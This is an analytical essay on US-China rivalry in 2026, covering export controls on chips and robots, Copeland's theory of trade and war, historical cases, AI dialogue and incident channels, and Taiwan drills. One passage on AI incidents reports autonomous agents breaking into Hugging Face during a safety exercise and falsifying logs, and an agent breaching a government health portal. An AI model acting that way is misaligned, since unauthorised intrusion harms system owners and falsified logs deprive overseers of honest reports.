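The robot controls of 30 November show how hard it can be to identify a reprisal. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls them tit-for-tat for the American restrictions of July. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), from China's state news agency, gives only the official reasons, which are the robots' military uses and China's duty to prevent proliferation. It adds that Beijing had given advance notice to countries with which it holds export-control talks. The controls could also be a response to the chip rule,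 which came two weeks earlier. An analyst measuring how quickly China retaliated could therefore defend an answer of four months or two weeks, or conclude that the controls were not retaliation at all.

There was less doubt in August, when Beijing openly presented its drone controls as part of a response to American measures. The same package included sanctions on American organisations and China's first national-security investigation into imported goods, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). The truce held this time too, and Xi went to Washington the following month. So at least twice in 2026, controls have tightened while diplomacy stayed cordial. But the chip rule had barely begun to have practical effects by the start of December, so its full impact on relations is still to come.

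### Strategy or domestic politics?

A control adopted for domestic reasons is weaker evidence of a slide toward war, since the same scandal or election could have produced it in a calm year. Domestic politics played a large part in the November rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it, although the Commerce Department issued it. According to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher limits, and Trump defended Lutnick for trying not to damage relations with China.

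Some Chinese observers give the same explanation. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, blamed "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in making American policy look petty, but American reporting also suggests this explanation.

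The plan predated the scandal. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* reported that the administration had drafted curbs on chips going to those two countries by July 2025. In late August 2026, well before the scandal became public, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* described work on the remote-access restrictions. The scandal probably explains why the rule came out that week, and a much steadier aim of slowing China's AI explains most of the rule's content.

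The exemptions fit mixed motives. The rule spares systems that recommend products or videos, which makes sense if the target is frontier AI rather than Chinese business in general. The exemption for American-owned companies benefits them commercially, because it leaves them well placed to take over capacity that Chinese customers have to give up.

Beijing's response also depends on why it thinks Washington is imposing the controls. Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions in Trump's administration, which gives them a reason to protect their relationship with the president, according to Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That makes an angry response less likely for now. But domestic pressure for controls can last for years. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats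 in the new Congress to press for stricter controls from January. If Chinese leaders conclude that American politics will keep producing new restrictions whoever is president, they may become as pessimistic as if the restrictions were part of a grand strategy.

### How lost trade could make war attractive

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the American political scientist Dale Copeland argues that pessimism about future trade can lead to war. Liberal theorists hold that trade prevents war because both sides would lose by fighting, while many realists reply that a state may fight to escape dependence on a rival. Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on what leaders expect. A state that relies heavily on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue. If it expects to be cut off, it may seize what it needs, or fight before its economy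 and armed forces decline.

The logic, which Copeland first set out in an article in 1996, is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that trade continues, *B* the benefit if it does, and *C* the cost of losing it after the economy has come to depend on it. Then:

*expected value of continued peace = p × B − (1 − p) × C*

In an example with invented values, the benefit of trade is 10 and the cost of losing it is 30. If leaders are 90 percent sure that trade will continue, peace is worth 6 to them. If they are 50 percent sure, it is worth −10. If they thought war was worth −20, they would still prefer peace at that point, and would choose war only if their confidence fell below 25 percent.

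Now suppose that war with a nuclear power is worth −1,000. The worst outcome of peace is −30, so no loss of trade would make war the better choice. The argument can then hold only if leaders think they could keep the war limited, or if being cut off would expose them to something nearly as bad as nuclear war.

In Copeland's theory, the pace of controls matters only through its effect on what leaders expect. Ten restrictions that Beijing had long anticipated may matter less than one that changes its view of the next decade. Promises of future sales also affect expectations. In November Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, among its most advanced, could go to China in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Meanwhile, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. An observer applying the theory would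 need to know whether Beijing expects controls to loosen or tighten.

The main practical problem with the theory is that expectations are hard to observe from outside. Historians can recover them from archives, but they already know which crises ended in war and may notice pessimism more readily in those cases. Hostility can also cause both the expected loss of trade and the war, in which case the trade restrictions would be a symptom of hostility, not a cause of the war.

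### Japan in 1941 and the Soviet bloc

Japan is the best-known case in Copeland's favour. It bought roughly 80 percent of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel in July 1940 and scrap iron that September, but Japan did not attack. On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch government-in-exile followed. Japan could still apply for permission to buy oil, but American officials released no money to pay for it, so sales stopped.

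Japan had less than two years' supply of oil, and the stock shrank with every month of negotiation. In September its leaders agreed to prepare for war if diplomacy had brought no result by early October, and later extended the deadline to the end of November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 134 days after the freeze. It planned to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies to replace the lost American supply.

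The embargo did much to determine when Japan attacked, but the conflict predated it. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had decided to advance into southern Indochina before the asset freeze. Its leaders also knew that America's naval building programme would soon leave their fleet far behind. An observer in August 1941 could have learned more from the switch to an almost complete cutoff, imposed on a country already at war and with dwindling oil reserves, than from the number of restrictions over the previous year.

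The Western embargo of the Soviet bloc lasted far longer and did not end in war. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a body called CoCom to coordinate limits on exports of weapons, nuclear materials and advanced industrial technology to communist countries. They shortened the lists of restricted goods in 1954 and 1958, then tightened controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. American and Soviet forces never fought an open war in those years, although Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War.

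Changes in the embargo mostly followed political events. For instance, the United States cut off trade with China in December 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, so that embargo came too late to serve as a warning.

Copeland's theory is consistent with the Soviet case, since Moscow never depended on Western trade. The Soviet Union had its own oil, copied Western computers such as IBM's System/360, and stole what it could. Copeland argues that hopes of more trade helped bring about the détente of the early 1970s and the end of the Cold War. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, unlike Japan in 1941. Because the two cases differ in both trade dependence and nuclear deterrence, comparing them cannot show whether low dependence or deterrence kept the peace with the Soviet Union.

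Wars can also start without an embargo, so an observer who relied on trade restrictions as a warning would miss some of them. Britain and Germany traded heavily until 1914, and the Soviet Union was still delivering grain and oil to Germany when the German army invaded in June 1941.

### Is computing power like oil?

Losing oil was so dangerous for Japan because oil was vital, Japan's reserve was shrinking, and there was no peaceful substitute. The same is only partly true of computing power, or compute.

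China depends on foreign hardware. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese firms got about 24 percent of the country's AI compute by renting it abroad and another 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Before the November rule, the institute expected rented capacity to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times. Estimates of smuggling are bound to be rough, but the United States appears to have put a large part of China's expected growth in AI compute at risk.

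Losing it would slow Chinese companies down, but it would hardly stop China's armed forces from operating. The rule also leaves some commercial uses unrestricted. Mint reported that researchers in both countries put Chinese models roughly six months behind American ones, with the gap likely to widen. That lag is a commercial handicap and possibly a military one, but it is less serious than the prospect Japan faced in 1941 of a navy without fuel.

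Chips also last, unlike oil, which can be burned only once. A chip that China already owns will run for years, but rented compute can disappear on the day a licence runs out. China's own chips may become less valuable as American firms install better ones, so its relative position could decline even if its stock doesn't shrink. That is a reason for anxiety, but it doesn't create a deadline for China to act.

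The evidence on substitutes is thinner. If the institute's estimates are right, more than half of China's AI compute came from chips it made or legally imported, but the estimates don't separate the two. After the rule came out, shares in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent, while shares in two Chinese model developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, fell by as much as 6.5 and 6.8 percent. Investors evidently expected domestic chips to replace some of the lost supply, but not soon enough or well enough to protect model developers. China could also try to smuggle in more chips.

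War would be a poor way for China to get the chips that export controls deny it. In 1941, Japan could hope to capture oilfields and repair them, but Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and fighting could wreck them. A war would probably also end China's remaining imports of American chips.

A 2025 essay in the Cairo Review makes the strongest case that chip controls could nevertheless lead to war. It argues that if Beijing came to believe American companies were about to use Taiwanese chips to build an AI as capable as people across the board, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not. In Copeland's terms, the cost of being cut off would then include permanent weakness, and *C* could become enormous.

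The essay also argues that the controls have not stopped Chinese firms from keeping pace. Those two claims are in tension, since China would have less reason to fight over controls that don't hold it back. The danger is greatest if the controls work and Beijing believes that the resulting gap will be decisive. If both sides expect a six-month lag to last, or even widen somewhat, Beijing is still far from believing that.

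Gallium is more like oil than chips are, because factories use it up, and the United States depends on China for it. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times. China's ban on exports to the United States lasted from December 2024 to November 2025 and caused shortages there. Evertiq reported that some companies got around the ban by routing shipments through third countries. The United States, a nuclear power, had lost legal access to its rival's supply of an important input, and its government responded by bargaining. This is only one case, and gallium matters less to a modern economy than oil did to Japan's. It is still evidence against the idea that cutting off a strategic material leads quickly to war.

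### Escalation that would tell us something

Since new controls are routine, an observer should look for changes that would be unusual in a managed rivalry. Four seem worth watching:

- Retaliation without pause. China suspended its controls of 9 October 2025 within a month. An exchange that ran for six months, with each suspension lapsing and neither leader willing to meet, would break the pattern of recovery.
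- A cutoff with a deadline. The warning would be an almost complete loss of some vital input, together with a political demand and a date after which the victim's position becomes much worse. The November rule has a deadline, but it applies to data-centre operators and comes with no demand on Beijing.
- The end of all exceptions. Washington might withdraw H200 licences, ban older chips, and forbid the servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own. China might do the same with minerals for civilian use. Each side would then have little trade left to lose.
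- Enforcement by armed force. If warships began stopping merchant vessels to search for chips or minerals, a dispute over licences would have become a military confrontation.

Export controls are costly signals because they cost the government's own companies money, but they mainly signal a wish to hold the rival back. The first three signs in the list would raise the probability of a slide because they reduce what either side stands to lose by fighting, though there are too few precedents to measure by how much. For a cutoff with a deadline, a likelihood ratio from 2 to 10 seems defensible, which would raise a 5 percent estimate to between 10 and 34 percent. The lead time might be a few months, judging by Japan, the only case available.

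The next evidence will come in early 2027. The truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls expire on 10 January, the suspension of the minerals ban on 27 January, and the grace period for data centres on 17 February. Renewals and a reasonable number of licences would suggest managed rivalry, even if either government announced another control in the meantime. If all three dates passed with no renewals, no licences and no further meetings, relations would be worse than at any time since the truce began.

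## What does it show when official talks on AI continue or stop?

Past cases give little support for treating continued talks as reassuring or a suspension as a warning. Japan was still negotiating with the United States when it attacked Pearl Harbor, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in 1983 and later came back. It is therefore only weakly reassuring that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after Washington announced its latest chip rule.

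### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, and it complained about American restrictions. The account lists officials responsible for diplomacy, science, industry and commerce, but nobody from either defence ministry. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks.

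In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The promise was specific but narrow. It did not cover conventional weapons or the computers that warn of an attack, and it included no way to check compliance.

The talks then lapsed without either government declaring them suspended. A new American administration took office in January 2025, and no second round followed. During the gap, the two countries fought their worst trade war and agreed a truce. In May 2026, six months after that truce, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The return of the AI talks therefore confirmed an improvement in relations that had already begun, and would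 have been of little use for predicting it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the US and China would draw up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. By July they had announced few details (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

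Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng now handle tariffs and AI together. This gives the AI talks powerful sponsors, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end them. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the news agency AFP in May that keeping disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. If the trade truce lapses in January and the AI talks stop with it, the reason may have nothing to do with AI.

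On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and a separate channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing confirmed both but kept writing "AI" and said only that it respected the American wording.

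The two sides also did not define terms that matter much more than the name. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

### Did the November round take place?

Officials probably did not hold a separate meeting on AI. None had been publicly confirmed by the start of December, although the leaders themselves did discuss it.

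Bessent had raised expectations on 10 November by setting out what he hoped the Shenzhen summit would achieve, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. He said the summit would advance the new dialogue, whose purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the two sides' differences.

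A few days later the incident channel was still not operating, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Voice of America's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) attributes this to people briefed on the preparations, who spoke to Reuters.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the summit, reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety. It mentions an agreement to write an action plan for the whole relationship, but not a session of the AI dialogue or the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) appeared in Poland later that day.

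The Korea Times had taken the White House's deadline to refer to the leaders' own meeting, in which case it was met. But other bodies were quick to report their work that month. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November, as Ng reported, and its defence ministry publicised naval talks on the day they ended. Officials who had held a formal AI session would have had good reason to announce it too, though they may have met privately. Missing a target by a few weeks is also common in diplomacy, and would be about as likely in a managed rivalry as in a slide toward war.

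### An agreement that nobody wrote down

After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had gone well beyond the 2024 promise. He said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But according to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In Xinhua's version, Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning weapons or a deal.

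Bessent may have been describing a real private understanding, but it would be hard to tell whether anyone was keeping to it. He did not say which actions count as "major", and an officer who glances at a machine's target list for two seconds before approving it could count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents.

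The claim is weak evidence about the relationship, because neither government has published a promise that the other could accuse it of breaking. The sentence from Lima is slightly stronger evidence, since the White House at least publicly endorsed it.

### The military channels

Military talks have been stopping and starting for longer than talks on AI. On 5 August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, annual defence policy talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Under that agreement, signed in 1998, officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air.

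Six months later the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, 4 February 2023, and Beijing refused, although the two defence ministries had had a secure telephone link since 2008. China's ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Washington had also just postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing.

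Neither the cancellations nor the refused call led to fighting. Blinken met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks after the balloon came down, and he went to Beijing that June. Xi and Biden agreed to restore the military contacts in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024, 20 months after China cancelled them.

Talks between the US and Chinese militaries were still going in November 2026. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). They reviewed how well each side had followed the agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and settled the agenda for a working group in 2027. Arab News (2026) confirms that the meeting was held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In September, the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications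 between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The Shanghai meeting is slightly more informative than one held in a quiet month, because China went ahead with it even though Washington had given it a pretext to cancel by announcing the chip rule two days earlier. China had dropped the same talks in 2022 over a politician's visit to Taiwan. It may have acted differently this time because Taiwan angers Beijing more than chips do, or because Xi did not want to spoil a summit he was hosting.

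### Talking until the bombs fell

In 1941 US Secretary of State Cordell Hull and Japanese ambassador Kichisaburo Nomura met dozens of times to discuss China, Indochina and trade. Hull broke off the talks in July, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and resumed them in August. A second Japanese envoy, Saburo Kurusu, joined in November.

Part of Japan's government wanted the talks to produce a settlement, and the carriers that sailed for Hawaii on 26 November had orders to turn back if the diplomats succeeded. About a day after the fleet left, Hull answered Japan's last proposal by demanding that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina. On 28 November Tokyo told its envoys that the negotiations were in effect over but that they should not give that impression, and from then on the talks were a cover. On 7 December the two envoys delivered a note ending the negotiations about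 an hour after the first bombs fell.

Counting meetings would not have distinguished the period when Japan might still have settled from the period after it had decided to attack. Iraqi and Kuwaiti officials were also negotiating in Saudi Arabia until the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

A government can also want talks for hostile reasons that fall short of war. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, defended the AI dialogue in July 2026 as a way to see where China's AI was heading. Chow quotes her asking whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States.

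Other Japanese behaviour was more revealing than the talks. In the first days of December, Tokyo ordered its Washington embassy to destroy most of its codes and one of its cipher machines, and American codebreakers read the order. Faking this signal would have harmed Japan more than holding another meeting with Hull, because an embassy can hardly do its job without codes.

### The Soviet walkout of 1983

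On 23 November 1983 the Soviet delegation left the Geneva talks on medium-range nuclear missiles. The West German parliament had voted the day before to accept new American missiles, and Moscow had warned that it would leave if they arrived. In December Moscow also declined to set dates for resuming the talks on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

The walkout in Geneva followed two frightening events. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in early November a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed some Soviet officials. An observer could reasonably have seen the walkout as another step toward war.

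But the talks on conventional forces resumed in March 1984, and that July the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to modernise their hotline. Nuclear talks reopened in March 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty abolishing the class of missiles whose deployment had caused the walkout. The Soviet government had wanted to stop the deployment by frightening West European voters, and when that failed, it had little to gain by staying away.

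The nuclear talks were suspended for more than fifteen months, and the maritime talks were suspended for even longer after Pelosi's visit. Anyone who applied a one-year limit for resuming to a single set of talks would have classed both cases as slides toward war. The limit works better when applied to all contacts, since some of them resumed much sooner in each case.

### Anger, intent and accidents

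Governments cancel talks as a punishment because doing so is visible, kills no one and is easy to reverse. China sees especially little to lose in canceling military talks, because its officials have long suspected that crisis channels help the United States more. They compare these channels to a seat belt for a speeding driver, since American ships and aircraft could then operate near China with less fear of the consequences. On this view, a suspension shows that Beijing is angry about something specific, but it is weak evidence of whether Beijing means to fight.

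The frequency of suspensions supports this. Since 1996, one government or the other has suspended military or arms-control contacts in at least six years:

- 1999, after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade
- 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided
- 2008 and 2010, over American arms sales to Taiwan
- 2022, over Pelosi's visit
- 2024, over arms sales again

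Talks were suspended in about 20 percent of the years, all without war, so a suspension can be at most about 5 times as likely in a slide as in managed rivalry, or perhaps 10 times given the small sample. At 5 times, a new suspension would raise a 5 percent estimate of a slide to about 21 percent. If I guess that only half of slide years had a suspension, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the estimate would rise to about 12 percent. On the same guess, a year of uninterrupted talks would lower the estimate from 5 percent to about 3 percent. Neither result justifies much alarm or relief.

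The best reply to the punishment argument is that a suspension can be dangerous whatever the reason for it. If two warships collide while nobody is answering the phone, each side has to guess what the other meant. AI may make the guessing harder. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, who is also at Tsinghua, argues that observers may be unable to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack, and that AI leaves governments less time to find out. Xiao therefore recommends communication channels for AI incidents when it is unclear who or what was responsible.

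If AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the break-in was not an attack, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Agents have already broken into other systems. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

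Some evidence suggests that a working channel helps. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft toward it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that the Soviet government would not mistake the flights for an intervention in the war.

The evidence that losing a channel causes accidents is weaker. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. But that period began before China cancelled the maritime talks. The Pentagon reported fewer dangerous intercepts after the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023, but the summit could have led to both the drop in intercepts and the renewed talks.

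Observers should therefore estimate separately how likely it is that a government is preparing for war and how likely it is that an accident would escalate. A suspension of talks should raise the first estimate only modestly and the second by more, particularly if the suspended channel is the one people would need in an accident.

### What to measure instead of meetings

For the incident channel, an observer can ask how much work and embarrassment the two governments have accepted.

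| Measure | Easy to stage | Harder to stage |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | A telephone number for a senior official | An office in each capital with engineers on duty who can judge a technical report |
| Threshold for notification | A promise to report "serious incidents" | A written list of events that oblige each side to call |
| Response time | An announcement that the line is open | A maximum time for replying, and regular tests |
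| Use in a real incident | A ceremonial first call | A prompt warning about one's own failure that later proves accurate |

Specialists interviewed by VOA after the September summit discussed which AI incidents should prompt contact between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials would have nothing to pass on. He suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country as one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

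Under Triolo's threshold, the channel might be used every month, which would give staff practice and outsiders something to assess. Under Chan's, it might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. Regular tests, like the hourly test messages Washington and Moscow exchanged on their hotline, would partly solve that problem.

A real warning would be the best evidence, because governments have strong reasons not to give one. A government that reports a runaway system admits that one of its companies lost control, and it may reveal how that system works. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect such information. Trump's remarks in September were not encouraging. CBS News reported that he said of America's lead, "I'm not looking to open it up." Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of that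 summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present.

These measures are harder to observe than meetings. The governments could publish a threshold or name an office, but they might keep response times and calls secret, at least for a while. Outsiders may not learn whether the channel works until an incident becomes public and journalists ask who called whom.

An unanswered call would not show that an attack was coming. After American and Chinese military planes collided in 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, yet the dispute over the American crew ended in 11 days without fighting. It would be more worrying if Beijing or Washington closed the military, trade and AI channels together, named no grievance and no condition for reopening them, and began withdrawing its diplomats. A government that suspends talks as a punishment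 has to say what it is punishing if it wants the other side to change its behaviour, so punishment would be a poor explanation for such a stop.

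## Can military exercises around Taiwan give warning?

Exercises are a weak warning of an attack on Taiwan because China holds so many of them. Every year from 2022 to 2025, its forces held at least one large, publicly announced drill around the island, and none turned into an attack. But China could use the next one as cover, so outsiders can't ignore them. Steps that a government rarely takes for practice, such as commandeering ferries across the country, are much better evidence. These steps would probably come months before a full invasion, but a blockade might need hardly any of them.

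### What Taiwan counts, and what it leaves out

Every morning Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense reports the Chinese aircraft and ships it detected in the previous 24 hours. Most published figures on Chinese military pressure come from these reports, which contain several different measures:

- all Chinese military aircraft detected near the island
- aircraft that crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, or entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ), an area beyond its own airspace in which it logs approaching aircraft
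- warships
- "official ships", which the ministry has reported only since May 2024

The two aircraft counts are easy to confuse. Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped*, reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, made more than 5,400 flights near Taiwan in 2025. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, count 3,764 for the same year because they include only flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone (ADIZ). Researchers also differ over which ships count as official. Lin and colleagues, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describe official ships as coastguard and other law-enforcement vessels, while Reed (2026), of the Taiwan Security Monitor at George Mason University, includes research ships.

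Monthly ship figures add up the daily counts, so a destroyer that stays for a week counts seven times. Lin and colleagues' average of 221 warships a month since May 2024 therefore means about seven on a typical day.

The ministry's figures do not show what a ship or aircraft was doing, and they leave out forces that are too far away. *China Concentrates J-20 Fighters And H-6 Bombers In Massive Air Exercise* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that nearly 300 Chinese aircraft gathered in October 2026 at 11 airbases in China's western desert, where satellite images normally show 80 to 100. The gathering, probably for an exercise known as Red Sword, was one of the largest of Chinese air power in years, but a count of aircraft near Taiwan would not have included it. The categories above also leave out the civilian ferries that might carry an invasion force.

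Other observers fill some of the gaps. Japan's armed forces report Chinese warships passing through the straits between Japanese islands, China's Maritime Safety Administration announces the sea areas it closes for live firing, and researchers track ships by satellite and radio transponder. CSIS's *The Geometry of Coercion*, which uses such open data, found that the daily average number of Chinese coastguard vessels entering Taiwan's near waters rose by more than 500 percent between January 2020 and December 2025.

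### From Pelosi's visit to Justice Mission

On 2 August 2022, the day House Speaker Pelosi arrived in Taipei, the Chinese military announced live-fire drills from noon on 4 August to noon on 7 August. The Takshashila Institution's *Sounding the Bugle* (2026) gives the text of the announcement. China had held five more large drills by the end of 2025.

| Date | Drill | What came before it | Reported details |
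|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | No special name | Pelosi's visit | Ballistic missiles flew over Taiwan |
| April 2023 | Joint Sword | President Tsai met the next US House speaker in California | Three days of drills |
| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | President Lai's inauguration | 46 naval vessels over two days |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech | 153 aircraft, 111 of them in the ADIZ |
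| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Lai called China a hostile foreign force | 135 aircraft, 38 naval vessels and 16 rockets |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Washington approved a record 11.1-billion-dollar arms sale | 27 rockets; disruption to 857 international flights |

Justice Mission was a rehearsal for a blockade. China announced drill zones around Taiwan's main ports, and several reached inside the island's 12-nautical-mile territorial waters. Reed, Connell and Walberg, in *Creeping Closer*, call it the most significant joint exercise since Pelosi's visit. Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, found that it used about as many forces as earlier drills but thought the tasks they practised had moved closer to those of an invasion. But it was in some ways milder than the 2022 drills, because no ballistic missiles crossed the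 island and no aircraft carriers took part.

All six drills followed something Beijing disliked, which makes them look like punishments, although a drill can also serve as practice. The pattern is too irregular for reliable forecasts. After Strait Thunder-2025A, many observers expected a "B" drill in October 2025, when Lai was due to give another National Day speech. Lai left out the wording that most annoys Beijing, and no drill took place.

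Daily activity between the named drills also grew. Taiwan recorded 380 flights into its ADIZ in 2020, or about one a day, according to Lawfare's *Water Wars*. By 2025 the average was more than ten a day. The largest jump came in May 2024, after Lai took office. The quietest month between then and the end of 2025 had 209 flights, well above the earlier monthly average of about 139, calculated from Lin and colleagues' figures.

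China held large announced drills around Taiwan every year from 2022 to 2025, but had not held one in 2026 by mid-November. If all five were years of managed rivalry, drills occurred in 80 percent of managed years. Even if a slide toward war made a drill certain, a drill would be only 1.25 times as likely as in a managed year, so seeing one would raise a 5 percent estimate of a slide to at most about 6 percent. Five years is a small sample, and the true rate in managed years could be as low as 34 percent, but even then a drill would raise the estimate only to about 13 percent.

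### Fewer aircraft and more ships in 2026

In 2026 the measures began to diverge, with fewer aircraft near Taiwan but more Chinese ships east of it and around islands that Taiwan controls. Zhang counted 1,334 aircraft in the first half of the year, less than half the number a year earlier, and a record number of days with none. The Spanish news agency EFE calculated from the ministry's reports that the total had reached 2,335 by 3 November, 49 percent below the same period of 2025 (Antena 3 (2026)).

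Ho and Morris, of the Asia Society, examined whether China had simply moved the pressure from the air to the sea. Between 1 January and 19 August, flights fell by 1,840, while sightings of official ships rose by only 274, and total activity fell by 30 percent. They concluded that the mix had changed and that overall volume had also fallen. The total is weak evidence because it counts a fighter's flight of an hour or two the same as a ship's presence for a day, but the drop in flights is too large to dismiss.

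The reasons for the decline are uncertain. Experts Zhang interviewed mentioned better relations with Washington, American arms sales, and unofficial contacts between Beijing and Taipei. A temporary pause for diplomacy is also possible, since The Daily Signal's *What to Expect in PLA Activities Near Taiwan* describes earlier dips around holidays and around the Trump–Xi meeting of October 2025. Purges may also have contributed. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Communist Party confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including a former vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. The Red Sword exercise cannot be the cause, because aircraft began gathering for it in mid-October, a year after the decline started.

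In October, an analyst who followed only aircraft would have concluded that the danger was receding, but one who followed the coastguard would have thought it was growing.

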